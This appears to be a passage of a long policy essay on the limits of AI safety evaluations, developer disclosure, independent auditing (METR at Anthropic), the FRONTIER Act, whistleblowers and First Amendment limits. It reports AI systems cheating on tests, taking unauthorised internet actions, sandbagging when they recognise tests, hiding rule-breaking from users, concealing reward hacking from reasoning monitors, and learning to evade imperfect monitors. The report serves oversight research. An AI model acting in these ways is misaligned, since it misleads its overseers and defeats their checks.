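Each developer chooses its own safety tests, so two companies' reports rarely show whose model behaves better. An outsider can run the same tests on every model and count, for instance, how often each one cheats.

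Cheating is worth measuring because it can lead to worse behaviour, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find test answers. Cheating also makes other test results less reliable. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability tests and warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the test.

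Outside testers also find problems that developers have not reported. On 4 August the same institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests of models that developers had shared with it. None of the agents in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

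An outside test can still give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Anthropic found this problem when it built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring how they would behave on the real internet.

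## What can developers report about capabilities they have not found?

A developer's report can be accurate and still omit a model's most dangerous ability, because nobody at the company has found it. Developers do not design a model's abilities one by one, so they have to discover them by testing. Bengio and colleagues write that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers still poorly understand how models work internally, so nobody can list a model's abilities by inspecting it.

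Testers can't safely infer one ability from another either. A person who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus, but leading models in early 2026 could solve graduate-level science problems and still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A model that fails an easy question about laboratory work might therefore answer a hard one.

Developers are also unsure which parts of training produce which behaviour, which makes it hard for them to forecast surprising traits. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from the early stages of training, including one in which the model imitates sample answers. The researchers had expected later stages, such as the one that rewards good outputs, to matter more. They don't claim that the finding holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.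 Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure why a trait becomes more common during training, a subject that researchers still mostly discuss with qualitative arguments.

### A test score is a minimum

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor prompts, the wrong tools or too little time. Capability elicitation is the effort to rule out these testing problems, but testers can never rule them out completely, so a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

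The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this limit in April 2026 when it tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it had used them all, and AISI expects it would have got further with more, so its average partly reflects how many tokens AISI allowed.

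Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that control industrial machinery. AISI warns against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers in the way. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), AISI has also reported that the version of Mythos Preview released to selected companies completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The failure described above probably involved an earlier version.

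Tests can overstate the danger too. AISI's simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. The 22 steps are a minimum for what the model can do on that network, but not for the damage it could do elsewhere.

### The tested model and the model in use

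Testing takes time, and developers often keep training the model while it goes on. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", a version of the model saved shortly before release. This is a reasonable compromise if the model changes little afterwards, but Mythos Preview changed a lot. Epoch AI found that an early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version released in April was much better. Some people who called Mythos unremarkable were accurately describing results from the weaker version.

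A model can also gain abilities after its release. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from letting models use more computation as they answer. Other companies can add software that lets the model plan, remember and use tools. Further training can also require little data, and some researchers have trained highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger one.

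Suppose Alder tests its model thoroughly in March and reports that the model can't design a workable experiment. In June a customer connects the model to a database of laboratory methods and a program that checks each plan for mistakes. With these tools, the model can design one. The March report was accurate, but it described the model without those tools. If Alder has published the model's weights, it can't recall the model or see what people are doing with it.

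### Models that recognise a test

The arguments so far depend on the model trying equally hard in a test and in real use. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability (researchers call this sandbagging) or follow rules that it would break elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues found that during 2025 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in the tests. Both could let a dangerous ability go undetected. The newer models in Anthropic's simulated break-in at least stated that they had noticed the simulation. If they had noticed it without saying so and behaved well, their results would have been hard to interpret.

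Developers now address the problem in their reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) based its claim that a model had no consistent dangerous goals partly on the model's limited capability for "subtle reasoning about evaluation". This argument is fair for a weak model but becomes less convincing as models improve.

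The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes misbehaviour that appeared without a deliberate attack. Google's Gemini 3 was running a simple agent from an official tutorial when a tool returned something unexpected. In its written reasoning, the model identified the relevant rule and a way to follow it, then broke the rule and planned how to hide this from the user. It also reasoned about what evaluators could observe. The post covers only one setup, so it can't establish how often this happens. The deception could be detected only because the model had written it down.

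### When training hides the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. Anthropic's researchers treat this written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The researchers also rerun a scenario with small changes to see whether the model behaves differently. Google has evidence that training can make the written reasoning less reliable.

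Google analysed a small training run, separate from its commercial models, in which the scoring process penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. The company wanted to see how this affected reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests but doesn't work. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

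If shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and those not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for signs of cheating would have reported a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the other one. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

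Penalising bad actions instead of bad words can cause a similar problem. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and loses points if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. The agent then averages 5 points if it obeys the rule, and 9 points minus the expected penalty if it breaks it. With a 20-point penalty, breaking the rule earns more on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to one in ten, but training still rewards the violations the monitor misses. More training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor.

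Baum offers this as an explanation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The argument is theoretical, and the incident alone can't confirm it. But it is a reason to be careful with a report that a model's violations have fallen since the last version. The developer may have trained the model to behave better or to break rules where nobody looks, and either would lower the reported number.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

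Even if a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, a clean test record only limits how high its failure rate could plausibly be. Suppose Alder sends its model 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. Call the true failure rate *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance of 10,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. For any long run of tests without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this bound.

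A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures in a billion similar uses. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, so the industry could reach a billion uses in about a day.

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But Alder can't tell a perfect model from one that fails once in a million uses. A model with that failure rate has a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, but it would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, Alder would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

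Anthropic's July review found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. If each came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a reviewer who picked 10,000 of those runs at random would have had about an 80% chance of missing all three.

The upper bound rises if the tests are not independent. Alder might have written 100 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times. If rewording never changes the model's response, Alder has effectively run only 100 tests. The bound also rises if the checkers miss some failures. The table includes a case in which they miss 36%, roughly the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned at the end of Google's run.

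| Alder's tests, all apparently clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent tests | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 independent tests, but checkers miss 36% of failures | 4.7 in 10,000 | 470,000 |
| 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times with no effect | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 3 billion independent tests | 1 in a billion | 1 |

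Most failures do no damage, because a person who gets one dangerous answer usually needs many more, along with materials and skill. For some requests, though, even a handful of failures would be too many, and developers cannot practically run enough tests to rule them out.

### Why real use is not like the tests

The calculation holds only if the tests and real uses are like random draws from the same pool. Attackers deliberately break this assumption. Suppose one wording in a million gets past Alder's safeguards. Ordinary users would rarely come across it, but an attacker can have a program try millions of wordings until one works, then post it online. Everyone who copies it will succeed almost every time, so the failure rate that Alder measured on typical requests can't be used to estimate how often these users get past the safeguards.

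Attackers can also split a forbidden project into small requests that look harmless. Bengio and colleagues note that this sometimes works even though safeguards have improved. A test that scores each answer separately would count every reply as correct behaviour.

Ordinary use also differs from the tests. People give agents long tasks, strange files and broken tools, like the one in the Gemini 3 tutorial. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* gives two reasons why tests fail to predict real-world performance: scores may be inflated, or test conditions may differ materially from real ones. Models also tend to do worse in languages other than English, so a safeguard that works in English may need separate testing in Swahili.

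Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this. With 100,000 clean tests, Alder could lower its upper bound to 3 in 100,000, but only for situations like the ones it tested. It could make the tests more realistic by basing them on records of how people use its older models, but people may use a more capable model for things they never tried with the older ones.

### Could anyone have predicted Mythos?

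If abilities improve at a steady pace, a developer could at least forecast its next model's abilities and prepare for them. Mythos Preview is a good test of this idea because Anthropic described its hacking ability as a leap. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026.

The group distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

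A forecaster who had extended the trend line would have expected this level of skill around November 2026, but it arrived in April. The forecast would have had the direction right but the date too late to be much use to a company that needed months to prepare its safeguards.

Some observers were less surprised. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 had already made a notable jump in February 2026. The commentator thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed, though the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break. A developer knows how large its next model will be, so it might have made a better forecast than outsiders. But thezvi gave this explanation after the results were known,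 when it is much easier to decide which factors mattered.

Testing did better than forecasting. Anthropic measured the jump before a wide release and gave the model only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Outsiders had more trouble judging the size of the jump, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. The gap between the two models became clear when researchers released harder benchmarks. On one of these, ExploitGym, even the highest achievable score is uncertain. Its creators think only 60–70% of the problems can be solved, so a score of 65% might be perfect.

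It is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with an equal budget. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

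### What the developer knows

Alder can report its own results in enough detail for readers to judge what conclusions they support. For the microbe trial, this means the number of volunteers, their scores, the prompts and tools they had, and the model version they used. For a benchmark, it means the highest score anyone could realistically get. For a safety test, it means the number of separate scenarios, the total number of runs, and how Alder checked the answers. If Alder relied on the model's written reasoning, it should also disclose whether training ever rewarded or penalised that reasoning.

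A developer can also state how confident it is in its results. In its pilot report, Anthropic added a caveat to its tests of whether a model could carry out sabotage: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." A low score alone may reassure readers, but the caveat shows them that the company itself doesn't treat the score as reliable.

### What more testing would reveal

Some gaps in Alder's knowledge exist only because it has not yet spent the money or time to close them. It could give old and new models the same budget and compare the flaws they find. It could hire biologists to write better prompts, repeat its safety tests in ten more languages, or train a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible. What counts as a reasonable cost depends on the harm. A $200,000 trial would be extravagant if the worst outcome were a clumsy translation, and cheap if it were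 an epidemic. (A court would also ask whether the harm was foreseeable.)

Alder can tell readers the most about these gaps by reporting how its results changed as it tried harder. Suppose the model solves 30% of the problems when it can use up to one million tokens, 45% with ten million and 58% with 100 million. The score is still rising, so readers should expect an attacker with more money to do better. If the score had stayed at 30%, they could be more confident that extra computation alone would not help, though a new tool still might. Alder could also report how the score changed with the hours its experts spent on prompts.

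Alder should also list what it did not test. A company that would rather not know about a danger could leave out an easy test and present the omission as an honest gap. Readers could spot this more easily if Alder said roughly how much work each missing test would take, why it skipped the test, and when it plans to run it. For example, if Alder wrote "We did not test combinations with laboratory software, which would take two people a month," readers could ask why it had not done so little work.

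### What no current test can find

Alder can't close other gaps however much it spends, because nobody has invented the tests. Cheng gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This skill could help a model hide its intentions from people who read that reasoning. In October 2026, Cheng wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro still outperformed every current model at this. The benchmark that measures the skill did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew the model had it, and Google could not have reported it however open it wanted to be.

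The same is true of a model that always recognises tests and hides an ability without leaving a trace. Bommasani and colleagues blame part of the wider problem on the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

Alder can state the assumptions behind its conclusions, even though it can't list abilities it has never imagined. If its safety case depends on the model not having hidden anything, Alder can say so, describe how it looked for signs of hiding, and explain what evidence would change its mind. It can also commit to retesting the model when a better benchmark appears or when customers connect the model to a new kind of tool.

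The report can then describe how Alder will watch the model after release, including which records it keeps, how many it reviews, how quickly, and who has the authority to restrict the model. Bommasani and colleagues recommend collecting reports of harm after release because even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every bad outcome. If a model fails 1,000 times in a billion uses and Alder reviews a random 1% of them, its staff will see about ten failures, provided they recognise them. If nobody reads the records for three months, as happened with the oldest of the break-ins that Anthropic found in July, Alder will find those ten too late to help the first victims.

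Alder also can't monitor what people do with copies of the model on their own computers. A fall in recorded incidents could mean that the model has become safer or, if Baum is right, that it has learned during training to avoid the monitor.

Monitoring also works much better for frequent, minor harms than for an epidemic, because the first failure could be catastrophic. For such a danger, Alder can report which safeguards it has adopted on the assumption that the model has the ability, even though no test has found it. Several developers added safeguards against biological misuse on this basis in 2025.

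## What may stay confidential, and who checks it?

Some details that would help outsiders judge Alder's report would also help an attacker, a thief or a rival. If Alder publishes every prompt from its microbe trial, it shows attackers which ones worked. Developers give four main reasons for withholding information: misuse, theft of the model, trade secrets, and the danger of speeding up competitors. All four can justify keeping something from the public, but they are usually much weaker reasons for keeping it from a regulator or an auditor.

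Misuse is the easiest case to handle. Somebody has to read the volunteers' plans to judge how dangerous they are, but a few vetted biologists can do that in a secure room. The public version can then give the scores and the biologists' opinion.

Theft is a harder problem, because every copy of a security plan can be stolen. An inspector can examine how Alder protects its weights without taking documents away, whereas an agency that stored the plans of every leading developer would attract foreign spies. Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and had tried in May to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

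A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Regulators routinely handle such secrets, and American courts treat disclosure to the state very differently from disclosure to the public. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down the Massachusetts rule on cigarette ingredients, which Philip Morris had opposed, because the state could have published each brand's ingredients and destroyed the value of the recipes without compensation.

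The worry about competitors is partly about safety. If Alder has found a way to double the speed of its research, publishing the method could help every other developer build dangerous models sooner. Telling a regulator has no such effect unless the regulator's staff leak the method or take jobs with a rival. But withholding the method also protects Alder's profits, and an outsider who can't see the missing passage can't tell which reason mattered more.

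### Models used inside the company

These conflicts are sharpest for models that a developer uses for its own research. SB 53's quarterly summaries cover internal use, but the law doesn't list the facts they must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list. The list applies to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training data or testing other models, even if the public can also use it.

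Their first category is capabilities. A developer would report how its internal models score on a few benchmarks, how they differ from its public ones, and what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to the internal ones. Outsiders could then notice a jump in ability before a release. But rivals could also learn that a new model was coming, or see that Alder had moved computing power to internal research and feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give the sensitive figures to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements.

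The second is usage: which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These details indicate how far an accident could spread. If an internal model writes training data for its successor, for example, the successor could inherit its flaws. Disclosure might expose Alder's methods, or embarrass Alder if its staff review very few of the changes. The public could get a general description while an auditor gets the details.

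Safety mitigations, the third category, include monitoring systems and the developer's own attempts to defeat them. Outside experts can find weaknesses the developer has missed. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several. But a thief, or a model trying to avoid detection, could use a detailed public description of a monitor to get around it. Charnock and colleagues think a developer can safely say much more about how it trains a model to behave well than about the safeguards that catch bad behavior.

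The last category, governance, covers who can use the models, which uses the company bans, and what staff do when a model misbehaves. This information helps outsiders judge whether one employee could misuse a powerful system. The paper names two less obvious risks. A company might avoid examining its own practices so that it has nothing bad to report, or it might cite a rival's weaker rules to justify its own.

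Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours a developer watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that humans review. The last is the most useful because a percentage can be checked against records, whereas a developer could easily describe its safeguards in vague terms.

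They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record can later be used against them. Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how a company can leave readers with too low an estimate without stating anything clearly false.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research, though not yet doubling its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), the company also lowered its confidence in this judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

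The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

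METR could make this comparison because it had unusually good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

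Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

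This doesn't directly contradict the August report, because Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the current pace with an earlier one. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be speeding up research by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The true figure would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping in the earlier period. The private version of the report is better evidence that the public one was too reassuring.

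### What a reader can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also called the details commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

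METR was allowed to tell readers that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. It listed the missing evidence by type, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see how uncertain the benchmark result is, and that METR gets only 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models, but they can't check how METR got from the benchmarks to its overall judgment, whether 80% is a fair guess for AI's share, or whether Anthropic needed to redact so much. METR noted that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

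Whether to rely on METR depends partly on its record. METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report justified on balance, so it does not object to every redaction. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have published that finding.

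The terms of access are less reassuring, because Anthropic has varied them between projects. For METR's September tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted the summary and Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing. By November METR had sole control of its conclusions, but Anthropic still decided which evidence to release.

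Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends sharing secrets with evaluators instead of publishing them. That is reasonable if someone outside the company can decide that a redaction goes too far, but in November nobody outside the company could do so.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would give that power to a government official. It would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit an adequate plan for judging a developer's safeguards. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgment.

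The verifier could demand unredacted records and interview staff, and would have to report any important limit on its access. It would assess the company at least every six months and send each report to the company and the department at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on that explanation. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

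The company would publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days and give a reason for each kind of redaction. If federal or participating state officials thought the company had redacted too much, they could ask the department to read the original and decide. Under these rules, the public version of METR's assessment might have looked much the same, since the bill still lets companies redact trade secrets. But an official could have read the redacted material and asked Anthropic about it.

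### When auditors depend on the companies they audit

The bill lets each developer choose its own verifier. A verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for one that will be.

METR avoids the most obvious version of this problem by taking no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. It can afford this because it had about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But it depends on Anthropic for access, and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One member of the November team had also discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

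*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and some METR staff are close to people at AI companies, as METR discloses. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. METR's critical reviews show that it is more independent than Gyges allows, but they don't rebut the objection that Anthropic can revoke its authority.

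There is good evidence that auditors are more honest when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

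A legislature could copy all three changes. The regulator could assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers, as New York will do for its own office. The FRONTIER Act already contains a version of the third change, under which the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. But a second team would find it much harder to repeat a judgment based on 15 interviews than to measure a chimney again.

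Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. This gives the verifier a strong reason to report problems in writing. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If the verifier had only been careless, it would owe them nothing. Few organisations might take the work without some protection from lawsuits, but this goes further than necessary, because a cap on damages would also limit the risk of bankruptcy.

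The bill bans financial interests between auditor and client in the separate yearly audits of large developers, as well as payments that depend on the result. It leaves the department to write similar rules for verifiers. Those rules should also stop a verifier's staff from joining a developer they have recently assessed. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

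### Employees who speak up

Auditors see what they ask for, so they may miss things that employees know about. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public in 2024.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but not to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

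The main weakness is that SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed agents passing messages through a package service, as a team at OpenAI did in May 2026, might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they reasonably believe the company is breaking a law. Similarly, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation. Because the law requires so little on AI safety, an employee can see something very dangerous that isn't illegal. The EU's whistleblower rules extend to contractors and have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they too require a breach.

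The remedy is to protect anyone, including contractors, who works on a model and reasonably believes it poses a serious danger. The law could still bar them from disclosing technical secrets to anyone but a designated official.

### Researchers without an invitation

METR and the other evaluators a company chooses work by invitation. Researchers who test a public model on their own may lose their accounts or be sued for breaking the terms of service. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but companies can still sue. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright rules for research on AI models, partly because the researchers' difficulty was with terms of service, which the office could not change.

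Bommasani and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, which would protect researchers who meet set conditions. Researchers might have to avoid other people's data, report a dangerous flaw privately first, and give the company a fixed time to repair it. The company could still ban someone who used research as an excuse to obtain instructions for a weapon. Ideally, someone outside the company would hear appeals, because the company has an interest in treating an embarrassing discovery as abuse.

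A safe harbour doesn't give outsiders access to models that only the company's staff use, so they can't replace auditors for internal deployments. For public models, outsiders have an advantage over an auditor, because the company can't choose them or edit what they write.

### Can the government make a company speak?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts are more likely to uphold disclosure laws that require plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer whose advertisement promised no fees if a case failed but did not mention that clients might owe costs. It held that a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception. Later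 courts have applied this lenient test to rules with other goals, including health. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to post notices about state-funded abortions, but added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

AI risks are seldom uncontroversial, which matters in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2019 the court let the city of Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation, because the notice described them accurately. In 2023 it rejected a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators did not think the chemical caused cancer. Under these cases, a state could probably make Alder report what happened in its microbe trial, but would have more trouble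 making it announce that its model is dangerous.

Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 are more useful to developers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. It thought the law probably forced the companies to give opinions on contested subjects, and California later agreed not to enforce those parts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. The state argued that the resulting reports were confidential, but the court said the First Amendment still applied because businesses had to write them.

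A developer could use *NetChoice* against SB 53's quarterly summaries. The summaries are also confidential, and they require a judgment about a disputed future risk. California would reply that the social media laws concerned what users may say, whereas SB 53 concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own thresholds and describe them in its own words. California has the better argument on test results and incidents, which are facts about a company's own product, but predictions of catastrophe are more open to challenge.

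The courts have not settled how to distinguish facts from opinions. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended a California law on reporting climate-related financial risk during an appeal, but let a companion law on reporting emissions go ahead. The court gave no reasons, although the result would fit a distinction between forecasts and measurements. The most direct test for AI is xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, the training-data law. The company argues that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued, but this preliminary ruling leaves the constitutional question open.

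The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a verifier's criticism on its own website. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that California could not make a utility include a consumer group's newsletter with its bills. A developer might argue that the two requirements are similar, though companies have long published their financial auditors' opinions. Congress could avoid the dispute by having the Commerce Department publish the redacted report instead.

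## When does an AI developer fail to take reasonable care?

An AI developer breaches its duty of care when it omits a precaution that a reasonably careful developer would have taken. Juries usually decide this in American negligence cases, and they judge what the developer did rather than how hard it tried. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that an unpaid hobbyist would have to know the same common techniques as a paid expert, though a court would not expect either to use cutting-edge research that few people have adopted.

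Courts have decided few cases about general-purpose models, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases about barges, drugs and anthrax. The American Law Institute (ALI), whose summaries of the law often guide American judges, is trying to clarify the law. It approved work on *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024 and scheduled a meeting on a draft for June 2026.

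### The Hand formula

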